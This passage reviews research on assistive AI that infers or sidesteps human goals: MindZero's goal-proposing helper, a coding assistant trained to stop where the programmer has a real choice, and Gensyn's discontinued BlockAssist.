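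In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduced the need for known goals in training. They trained a language model to propose several possible goals for a person, rewarding it when those goals made the person's observed actions likely. A goal that includes every object in the house would explain almost any action, so they used a language model's check of whether each goal was plausible as the prior. In a study with 12 people doing simulated household tasks, the resulting helper sped them up by 19.7 percent.

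In tests with simulated people, the helper achieved a speedup of 19.1 percent when it tracked several goals and 10.3 percent when it tracked only the most likely one. In a simpler grid world, two large general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up.

An assistant may not need to infer the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. For each point in an existing program, the researchers found the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability, and trained the assistant to suggest that continuation. In the example with four buildings, this assistant would place the second,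 third and fourth blocks and stop at the fifth. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time.

The pretrained building assistant also acted when it was confident, but it was almost useless. The difference may be the data, since language models have learned from enormous amounts of human code, while the building assistant learned only from a model imitating five people. Acting on confident predictions also favors common choices, so a user who wants a wooden block where nearly everyone puts stone will get stone and have to remove it.

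An assistant could also learn from its own user over many sessions. The company Gensyn released BlockAssist, a public extension of AssistanceZero that retrained the assistant on the user's play after each building session. Because the user provided the demonstrations, the assistant could in principle learn her taste in houses instead of the average taste of strangers. According to Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)*, the company has since discontinued it.
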